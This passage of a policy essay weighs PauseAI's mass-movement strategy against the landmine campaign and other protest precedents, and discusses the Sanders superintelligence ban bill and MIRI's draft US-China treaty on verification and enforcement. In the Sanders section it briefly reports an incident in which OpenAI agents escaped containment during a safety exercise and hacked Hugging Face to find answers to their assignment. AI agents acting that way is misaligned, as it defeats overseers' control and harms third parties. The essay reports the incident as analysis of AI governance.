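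A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, objected that the US government had banned Fable, a model made by Anthropic, without visible public demand. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. But he argued that they will not adopt a lasting, internationally coordinated pause without it, because such a pause would constrain a powerful industry and the government's own ambitions. He added that another president could undo a ban like this one overnight.

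ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians also counts against PauseAI's approach, because ControlAI won their public support without holding demonstrations. Briefings alone can evidently get a politician to sign a statement. But signing a statement is much easier than voting for a measure that drives away investment, and the argument for organizing voters is strongest for votes of that kind.

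### Why landmine campaigners needed fewer voters

The landmine campaign worked mainly through mine clearers, surgeons, survivors and sympathetic diplomats, though public anger helped to change French policy. Few governments had to fear losing an election over mines.

Landmine campaigners didn't need a mass movement, partly because few people had much to lose from a ban. Mines were cheap, no large civilian industry depended on them, and ordinary people in most signatory countries gave up nothing. An AI pause would affect investors, employees and customers who expect to benefit from better systems. Da Rui and Fournes draw a similar contrast between AI and human cloning.

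The constituency argument is compatible with the norm life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink found that domestic pressure matters most before a norm reaches its tipping point, and an AI pause has not reached that point. PauseAI differs from the landmine model in the order of work. A campaigner following that model would look for a government willing to host negotiations and use the talks to build support. PauseAI wants to build support first, so that governments have a reason to attend. It also wants organizers in place before any sudden surge of participation, because by then it would probably be too late to start recruiting them.

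### PauseAI's record

PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, while Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million. PauseAI has used its money to build groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month apply to volunteer. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff.

The protests have grown quickly but are still small. A handful of people attended the first, in May 2023, and about 300 marched in London in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes call the London march the largest AI safety protest up to that time. But a politician would not see 300 people in a capital city as an electoral threat, especially since PauseAI shared the march with groups that had other concerns.

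Most of the other figures measure activity. Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, which produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, or perhaps a few hundred per country. PauseAI had no participation figures before it introduced the email tool for that campaign. Around 80 people trained at its Brussels conference for organizers, and some founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. This is good evidence that PauseAI can train organizers cheaply, but it is little help in judging whether any legislator has changed a vote.

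Brussels is also where PauseAI came closest to influencing policy. Eight MEPs attended its event at the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes say the event led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, to suggest conditional restrictions on developing models beyond certain capability thresholds. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model a couple of months after the letter, though the timing alone does not show that the letter was the reason.

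An attendee at the London march disputes one of PauseAI's more important claims. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of AI's present harms arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord" during a citizens' assembly after the march. The attendee, who supports PauseAI's existence, does not remember this happening. By the attendee's account, people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. If that account is right, the assembly is not evidence that PauseAI can turn worries about other harms into support for a pause.

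At the time of the essay, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to hire more widely and advertise. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. The training figures are some reason for optimism, but PauseAI has not yet shown that its methods work at anywhere near that size.

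### What earlier protests achieved

Campaigners have helped restrain several technologies that companies or governments wanted. In each case below, however, something besides protest also favored restraint.

| Case | What campaigners did | What followed | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe | They pressed supermarkets, held small protests and destroyed field trials. | Governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1999 for several years. | Mad cow disease had damaged trust in food safety. |
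| Nuclear power in Germany | They protested for decades and helped to build a Green party. | The government decided in 2011 to close all reactors, and the last shut in 2023. | The Fukushima accident in Japan changed public opinion. |
| Nuclear testing in Kazakhstan | A movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov protested from 1989. | The Soviet authorities cancelled 11 of that year's 18 planned tests. The site closed in 1991. | The Soviet Union was losing control of its republics. |
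| The US nuclear arsenal | The Nuclear Freeze campaign won referendums in nine states in the early 1980s. | President Reagan softened his language and signed a missile treaty in 1987. | A reforming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a deal. |
| CFCs | They publicized the danger to the ozone layer and urged shoppers to avoid aerosols. | The United States banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. | Chemical companies saw a market for substitutes. |

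Of these cases, the European campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging for a small group. GM companies were wealthy, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. No disaster had shown that the crops were dangerous, and most scientists consider approved GM foods safe. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five national governments said they would block new approvals.

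The protests were often tiny, but newspapers covered them. Two events unrelated to GM crops also happened to help campaigners. British officials admitted in March 1996 that mad cow disease could probably infect people, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Both events made people less willing to trust scientists and regulators with their food. PauseAI's fifth condition, readiness for an unplanned opening, clearly mattered here.

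GM campaigners had advantages that pause groups lack. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food and could easily buy something else, so supermarkets lost little by removing it, whereas AI products already have a very large number of satisfied users. Green parties were in government in several countries and could act on the campaign's demands. A few national governments could also block approvals for the whole European Union. But even a complete victory restrained the technology in only one region, and farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops.

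The Nuclear Freeze is closer to what PauseAI hopes to do. American voters pressed their own president, who then reached an agreement with a rival power. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating the protesters, but by 1983 he was telling his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained a hot issue. The campaign never got its freeze. The 1987 treaty, which Reagan needed Gorbachev to reach, abolished one class of missile, which was still a major achievement.

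These cases cannot show how often protest succeeds, because some kind of restraint followed in all of them. A fair test would include failures such as the protests against the invasion of Iraq. Millions of people in many countries marched in February 2003, and the United States and Britain invaded the following month. The successes do show that strong commercial and strategic interests do not always win. Where protest helped, protesters usually had help from allies in office or a shocking event, and often from both.

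Campaigners may also win something smaller than they ask for. In 2019 the British group Extinction Rebellion demanded that the country reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and Parliament set a target of 2050. A pause group might welcome a similar compromise on testing or licensing, but if the group is right about superintelligence, a limit that comes 25 years late would be useless.

### Disruption and radical flanks

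PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether activists should break the law, and research on other movements suggests that each may have a point. In 2022 the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate activism, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants who read about a faction using radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

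Social Change Lab, a protest research group, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The shift was small, and because the survey had no comparison group, other causes could explain it.

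Neither result shows that disruption helps the group doing it, and other experiments have found that extreme protest makes people less sympathetic to the protesters, usually because they find it harder to identify with them. Stop AI's blockades could therefore make PauseAI look sensible while making Stop AI unpopular, but only if the public can tell the groups apart. Most British adults already knew that environmental groups differ in their methods, but few people could name two AI protest groups.

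Academics who study movements also give disruption qualified support. The 120 surveyed by Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical or organizational factor in a movement's success. The word "strategic" makes this easy to agree with, since few people would favor careless disruption. The academics also thought disruption worked better for causes that already had broad public support.

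### Public concern and voting

Support for a pause appeared early. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 61% did when it asked again in July. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, used more neutral wording that spring and found 51% in favor and 25% against. A larger share, 70%, favored regulating AI in a way similar to food and drugs.

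Far fewer people treated AI as a reason to vote. In a 2023 survey, under 0.5% of Americans named it as their most important political issue. This does not rule out a voters' movement, because people can punish a politician over an issue that is not their top priority. Respondents in the same survey chose Medicare and Social Security just as rarely, yet American politicians know that voters care about their pensions. A better measure would be how many people have written to a representative, given money or changed their vote because of AI.

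In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a volunteer with PauseAI Australia described the gap between concern and action. Australian surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were worried about AI's negative effects, but at the volunteer's first meeting in a politician's office, staff members said that no constituent had ever raised the subject. PauseAI exists to close this gap, and the story suggests that a small effort could begin to do so, because staff who have heard from nobody would notice ten letters.

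In September 2026, after those polls, possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election rushed to publish AI proposals, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They must expect voters to care. But voters have varied concerns. Fortune also cites a poll showing that Americans had become more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment, and a pause group would have to connect that worry to its own much stranger fear.

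### The Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest sign so far that a national politician sees an audience for the pause groups' demands. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, announced it on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders's office described it as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two men unveiled the bill on 23 September.

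The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, and a strict regulator could argue that some existing systems already meet it. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

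The pause would last until a new federal body had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and Fortune reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. It therefore puts national law before a treaty, as ControlAI recommends. PauseAI's proposed pause could end only when developers could guarantee safety, a much stricter condition than having a working regulator.

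Fortune describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The current Congress also ends in early January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Sen. Bernie Sanders had tried a different approach in March. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop such construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It went to the Senate's commerce committee. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, his office's text of the same proposal, quote both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the later statement against superintelligence. Both were expert letters organized by the Future of Life Institute, and the bill quoted them about three years after the first appeared.

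Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' September announcement also referred to a frightening incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. Da Rui and Fournes want a movement to be ready to use events like this.

There is little sign, though, that organized voters moved Sanders. A petition on the messaging service Resistbot, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, asked senators to cosponsor the bill and had gathered 645 signatures toward a goal of 1,000. Expert warnings, a shocking incident and a sympathetic politician were enough to produce a bill. PauseAI can reply that they will not be enough to pass it, and the bill's long odds support this.

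### Polarization

A mass movement could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, with many people opposing a pause because their political opponents want one. PauseAI responds by staying nonpartisan. Da Rui and Fournes choose language and partners they think will be acceptable across the political mainstream, and present the problem as a race among a few companies that threatens everyone's freedom. The panelists at their European Parliament event came from four political families.

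American politics gives mixed evidence on whether this can work. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Fortune reports that he attended an AI conference that week alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Both men have also opposed new data centers. But the superintelligence bill crosses party lines less easily than concern about AI does. Its sponsors are leading progressives who describe their opponents as "AI oligarchs", and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

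A related danger is that people will see a pause as a Western project that hands the lead to China. Da Rui and Fournes reply that they want a binding international treaty and never ask for a unilateral pause. The Sanders bill complicates this reply because it would stop American companies before any other country had agreed to stop. PauseAI could support the bill as a step toward a treaty, but its opponents could then point to a unilateral pause that it had supported.

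### Drift

Movements can also lose their purpose as they grow. PauseAI expects this and has tried to prevent it through its structure. Chapters run their own activities but must accept a common charter and code of conduct. The central organization can revoke a chapter's license to use the name, and important press requests go to its communications director. Da Rui and Fournes think a precise demand is another safeguard, because a movement with one clear aim is harder to redirect than one with many grievances.

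Volunteers' experience suggests that the pressure is already strong. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. He said the chapter steers conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. The attendee who disputed the story of the London assembly also complained that PauseAI's speaker at the march never mentioned extinction. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" deliberately begins with employment. That is a sensible way to reach people who have never thought about superintelligence, but some of the people it reaches will want a movement about jobs.

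A movement can keep its message and still lose control of the law that results. Commenters on the essay discussed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads and which the railroads gradually learned to use for their own benefit. AI companies might likewise support a weak law that protects them from competitors and call it a pause. Da Rui accepted that this could happen and proposed to guard against it by having allied experts draft policy carefully and training members to spot imitations. Another volunteer recalled a meeting where a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns warned about such a trick within minutes, citing cases of greenwashing. Those habits would help, but legislators and lobbyists write the final text of a law, long after the march has ended.

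PauseAI's central controls also do not cover PauseAI US. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the public will credit or blame both organizations for what either does, however often the organizations explain the difference.

### Violence

Da Rui and Fournes consider most of the risks to PauseAI reversible, but say that an association with violence would be catastrophic unless PauseAI acted quickly. PauseAI teaches nonviolence as a principle, refuses to ally with anyone who advocates violence, and promises to publicly disown any faction that does. It also worries that opponents might stage an attack to discredit it.

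The radical flank experiments are somewhat reassuring but don't justify taking the risk of an attack lightly. Moderates looked better even when the radicals' tactics included property destruction and violence, but participants were reading about imaginary factions that were clearly separate. A real attacker might have attended PauseAI's meetings or used its slogans. The experiments also measured public sympathy, not access to politicians. PauseAI's strategy depends on legislators feeling safe associating with it, and one attack could end that even if opinion polls barely moved.

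## Can a ban work without the leading powers?

People who want to restrain advanced AI disagree about which countries have to join first. Browne and ControlAI would start with willing governments, much as Canada did on landmines. Da Rui and Fournes think an effective pause needs strong support in several major powers. MIRI would put the United States and China in charge of the arrangement. The disagreement is about how far a treaty can change the behavior of countries that refuse to join, and how much damage one of those countries could do alone. Almost three decades of the landmine ban provide good evidence about how countries outside a treaty behave, but little evidence about the danger from a single holdout.

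### How the landmine ban reached outsiders

The political scientist Adam Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), argues that a treaty can change standards of conduct even if the most powerful states reject it. His cases are the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. A widely supported treaty gives its members a common legal standard for judging any country, including one that never signed. A government that stays out isn't legally bound by the standard, but ignoring it becomes more awkward. The United States, for instance, refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty but still restricted its own use of mines.

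Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, has the best data on countries that have not joined the treaty. There were 31 when it was published. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, describes the current American landmine stockpile and policy.

| Activity | Signs of restraint outside the treaty | Signs of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Landmine Monitor reported use by only four of the 31 governments: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. | Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and Myanmar's forces have increased their use. |
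| Production | Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be producing or developing mines. | Eight other countries on the list of producers, including China, had not promised to stop for good. |
| Transfer | The United States has had a moratorium on exports since 1992. | The United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024, and Iran advertised mines for export. |
| Stockpiles | Few. The 55 million destroyed mines in Landmine Monitor's total belonged to treaty members. | The United States still has about three million mines. |

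These figures partly support Bower's argument, but they can't show how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Many of the 31 countries were not at war and had little reason to lay mines. The American moratorium began five years before the treaty, although the treaty may have helped it last.

Restraint outside a treaty is also easy to end. On 19 December 2025, according to FCNL, the Trump administration lifted the American prohibition on using anti-personnel mines. The new policy also permits production and transfer. A treaty member that wanted to do the same would have to notify the other members, explain its reasons and wait six months.

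Despite these gaps, mines appear to hurt far fewer people than they did before the ban. The ICRC's estimate from the mid-1990s works out to about 24,000 deaths and injuries a year. Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the newer figure covers only recorded casualties and includes casualties from other unexploded munitions. About half of the 2025 casualties (3,493) were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. So the treaty has not stopped some of the worst harm, but it could do a great deal of good without Russia, China or the United States.

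### Withdrawals near Russia

Some members have also abandoned the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland followed in January. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Lithuania has also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

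All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the reason for their decision. Russia had never joined the treaty, so in their view it restricted only one side in a possible war. Finland, which joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines, is already preparing to rearm. In October 2026 a Finnish colonel said the armed forces were asking suppliers about buying a million new ones (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). Finland has set aside about €100 million and expects its own factories to be producing mines by 2028.

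Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice, but a country at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members affirmed that Ukraine could not do this, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Ukraine had already missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and Landmine Monitor found increasing indications that it was using mines in 2024 and 2025.

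The landmine campaign condemned the withdrawals, and the other major humanitarian disarmament campaigns joined its statement. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged members to take "immediate and strong action". Norwegian People's Aid said that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have let countries set the rules aside in wartime, when civilians most need them. The members' ruling at least kept Ukraine's decision from becoming an accepted precedent, but none of the five departing governments changed its mind.

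Campaigners also argue that a ban can make a country safer. The International Human Rights Clinic suggests telling governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This argument is persuasive if the enemy has joined the ban, but it is much weaker in Finland or Estonia, because Russia, the enemy they fear, is already using mines in Ukraine.

The stigma against mines survived the withdrawals in most places. Five of the treaty's 166 members left, about 3%, and three countries have joined recently, including Lebanon, where there has been recent fighting. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162. Norway has stayed in even though it also borders Russia. The departing countries' allies still feel bound by the treaty. Swedish researchers warn that Sweden's strict reading of it prevents Swedish troops from planning or operating alongside Finnish mines,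 according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). Finland's decision will therefore cause it practical problems within NATO.

It was willing to accept those consequences because it feared an invasion. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by stigma alone, since governments increasingly talk about advanced AI as a matter of national survival. Mines are also a fairly minor weapon, judging by the ICRC's own study. A government that will abandon a well-established norm to get them back would probably abandon a newer norm for a technology it expected to decide a war.

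### Why one holdout matters more for AI

An army that stops laying mines spares some victims even if other armies continue. Pause groups think superintelligence is different because a single developer that lost control of its system could endanger everyone, including people in countries that had banned it. On that view, stopping most projects would save nobody if one of the others succeeded in building superintelligence.

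In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how much time a partial ban would gain. If only the United States paused, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Either delay could be useful if researchers needed only a little more time to make AI safe, but Scher and colleagues think that work may take decades.

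A simple calculation shows why partial compliance is so much less comforting here. Suppose five actors are capable of building superintelligence, and each has a 0.9 probability of obeying a ban, independently of the others. The probability that all five obey is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If five actors each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a superintelligence ban, there is a 41% chance that at least one breaks it. For a 90% chance that all five keep it, each would have to be about 98% reliable. If the same five were armies that would otherwise lay equal numbers of mines, a mine ban that each had a 90% chance of keeping would prevent 90% of the mines on average.

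The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out several things that would matter in practice:

- Countries react to one another. If all five would either obey or cheat together, the probability of full compliance would be 0.9. If no two would ever cheat at the same time, it would be 0.5.
- The calculation does not specify a period. If 0.9 were the probability for a single year, and each year were independent, the chance of ten years of full compliance would be about half of one percent.
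- The number of capable actors can change. A ban that covered five of them today might need to cover twenty later.
- Breaking a ban is not the same as building superintelligence. Other countries might detect a secret project and stop it, and the project might fail anyway.

The last of these is the main reason a ban could work better than the calculation suggests, and it explains why its supporters put so much effort into inspection. The number of actors could make a ban work less well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level falls to a third every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, which many more organizations could afford.

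The contrast with mines also depends on which harm a ban is meant to prevent. If the worry is unemployment or AI-assisted fraud, a country can protect some of its own people by acting alone, and each additional country helps. Pause groups cannot use the same reasoning for extinction, because they fear that one uncontrolled system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. Someone who doubts this should worry less about countries that don't join, but also has less reason to want a ban.

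### Verification, sanctions and force

Da Rui and Fournes count on support from several major powers to draw in holdouts, and they leave the treaty's design to specialists. MIRI has done some of that design work in its draft agreement, which would start as a deal between the United States and China and then expand to other countries.

The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. A developer would need permission for a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it on site. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

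MIRI names many precedents for these rules, including the CCW, but not the Mine Ban Treaty. The two agreements have little in common.

| Feature | Mine Ban Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First members | Any states that were willing | The United States and China |
| Control of the agreement | Members can amend it by a two-thirds majority. | An executive council, at first only the United States and China, decides by unanimous consensus. |
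| Checks on members | Regular reports and fact-finding missions | Chip tracking, inspections at short notice, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies |
| Pressure on outsiders | Persuasion and public criticism | Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which other members can remove the country's capacity to build superintelligence |

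MIRI's draft is what Docherty calls security disarmament. It gives the leading powers a veto, the feature of the CCW that campaigners against killer robots most wanted to escape. MIRI has a good reason for this, since a ban adopted over the objections of the United States and China would not cover the projects it was meant to stop.

The provision for force is the draft's largest departure from earlier weapons treaties. None of the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons lets members attack a country for having the weapon. MIRI's draft would let members attack facilities where someone was developing superintelligence. They could attack only in an emergency or after other measures had failed, and they would have to limit the harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that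 agreed procedures would make this less likely. That may be true, but humanitarian campaigners have built their authority on protecting people from weapons, and many would find it hard to endorse a treaty that permits bombing. Pause groups that teach nonviolence would face a similar difficulty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the threat of force in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a data center in the United States or China would risk the sort of catastrophe the ban was supposed to prevent, so the military provision could realistically deter only weaker countries. The council could not easily discipline its founders either, because it needs their agreement to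 act. If one of them cheated, the other's main option would be to leave and resume its own research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also concede that there was no political will for the agreement in 2025, and propose smaller steps toward it. The United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then warn each other about major training runs, and then test inspection methods together.

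### Whether rivals could trust a pause

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that such an agreement would fail because the rivals do not trust each other. Both would have to slow down at the same time, each suspecting that the other had not. Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because inspectors cannot examine an AI model the way they can examine a uranium centrifuge. He points out that within a year of the United States restricting chip exports to China, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei.

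MIRI would inspect the chips, which are physical and come from very few places. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher guesses that about three factories make the central component of nearly all AI chips. A single H100 uses roughly as much power as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is hard to hide. Amir's example is also weaker evidence against inspection than it looks, because China was the target of the export controls, while under MIRI's draft it would be one of the inspectors. The example counts more against MIRI's plan for controlling countries that don't join, which relies heavily on the same kind of export control.

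Scher is less confident about the rest of the plan. He is unsure whether inspectors could find small data centers, and he calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Chips could eventually report their own activity, but a government that owned them might tamper with the reports. Another approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that they could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. That would fail if companies learned to train models with less communication between the groups. Rivals could therefore have good evidence that nobody was openly conducting a huge training run and still worry about a clever team with a small cluster.

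How much verification the leading powers need depends on what their leaders believe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would want to cheat if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. They admit that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble, though they think this leader would be badly mistaken about the odds. Rivals can't inspect a leader's beliefs, so they would still have to plan for that mistake. Landmine campaigners, by contrast, never had to persuade generals that mines would destroy the army that laid them.

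Amir recommends measures that would benefit any country that adopted them, whatever its rivals did, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions and setting up crisis communications. Human control is a surprising example, because if it served every military's interests regardless of what others did, Russia and the United States should have had little reason to resist binding rules on it in Geneva. Crisis communications fit the argument better and would be a sensible early step toward MIRI's agreement, though they would not by themselves stop anyone from building superintelligence.

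### What middle powers can do

Even Amir sees a role for countries that do not build the most advanced AI. They cannot enforce a pause, but they can bring rivals together and propose wording that neither would accept from the other. Several governments began to try this in 2026. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asked companies to have models independently tested before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

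The signatories included Canada and Norway, which led the processes on landmines and cluster munitions, and South Africa, whose support had mattered in 1997. The United States, China and Britain were not on the original list, though Browne wants Britain to lead the effort for a ban. In October the Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president held a follow-up meeting with leaders from 29 countries. Kazakhstan's president, who signed the call, has also suggested a treaty under the United Nations, according to Helsinki Times' *President Tokayev* (2026).

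These efforts resemble the start of the Ottawa Process more in their membership than in their demands. The September call did not ask for a pause or a ban. November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) describes the risks of advanced AI as global but also aims to encourage its widespread adoption. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' concern at the UN in September but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). In early 1996, by contrast, more than 40 governments wanted a complete ban on landmines.

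Finland left the landmine treaty because Russia had not joined, and then signed the September call for controls on AI, a technology whose leading developers are in other countries. Zaghloul argues that the same security reasoning could undo the AI effort. Estonia and Latvia also left the treaty and signed the call. A government can reasonably want its rivals under control and refuse to disarm alone, but this position suggests that the three countries would not keep an AI ban for long if Russia or another adversary ignored it.

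Some middle powers have economic leverage as well as diplomatic influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands signed the September call. If the Dutch government made exports conditional on inspections, it could affect developers even in countries that hadn't signed any agreement. That makes the Netherlands a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Scher and colleagues would consider adding countries with this kind of leverage to their executive council. The landmine campaign had no comparable leverage, because mines were cheap and many countries could make them. But the Netherlands would face heavy pressure from Washington, and stricter controls would give China even more reason to build its own machines.

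### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test of the landmine model would be how American and Chinese companies responded if a group of middle powers banned superintelligence. If a company cancelled a training run or accepted inspections at home because of the ban, that would be strong evidence that Bower's argument extends to AI. If companies only withheld some products from those countries and kept training, the ban would have protected consumers there without reducing the danger that pause groups care about most.

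MIRI's approach depends more on early steps between the United States and China than on how many other countries express support. If the two governments began warning each other about large training runs and let each other's experts test inspection methods, Amir's pessimism would look excessive. If they would not take even those steps after a serious AI accident, it would be hard to see what could get them to accept limits on training.

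The landmine treaty will provide more evidence about whether countries show restraint under threat. Finland could keep its new mines in storage and lay them only in a war, which would leave part of the norm intact. It would be a worse sign for the norm if more countries withdrew without facing invasion, or if American forces used mines again now that their government permits it.

A ban's success also depends heavily on how much computing power the most dangerous systems need, which diplomats cannot control. If these systems continue to require enormous data centers, a ban has to bind only a few governments and their suppliers. But if improved methods let a small company train one on a modest cluster, even an agreement between the United States and China would leave too many other people able to build it.

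## Can general AI capabilities be stigmatized?

If a small team could one day train a dangerous system on a modest cluster of chips, inspectors might never find it. Stigma might still slow the team down, because it would need willing researchers and funders. Supporters of the landmine model count on this pressure because they expect disapproval to build before governments agree on anything. Campaigners stigmatized anti-personnel mines within a few years, but mines were unusually easy to condemn.

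### What made mines easy to condemn

Anyone could see what a mine did and connect the injury to the weapon. *Exposing the Source* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report on American companies that made mine parts, quotes Tun Channareth, who stepped on a mine near the Thai-Cambodian border in 1982. He cut off part of his own leg with an axe so that a friend could carry him to a medical post. General AI causes no distinctive injury. When it contributes to a fraud, a lost job or a cyberattack, the harm looks familiar, and a person or company is usually also to blame.

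Mines also had identifiable victims whom nobody could blame. In October 1995, a mine killed four children who were playing with it in Kigali. AI has some identifiable victims too. When the Global Call for AI Red Lines began in 2025, the press release from CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence mentioned recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI. By Keck and Sikkink's reasoning, these are the strongest cases campaigners have, because they involve bodily harm to vulnerable people and a fairly short causal chain. But they mainly support a demand for safer chatbots, which a company could meet by changing how its chatbot talks to people in distress while continuing to train more capable models.

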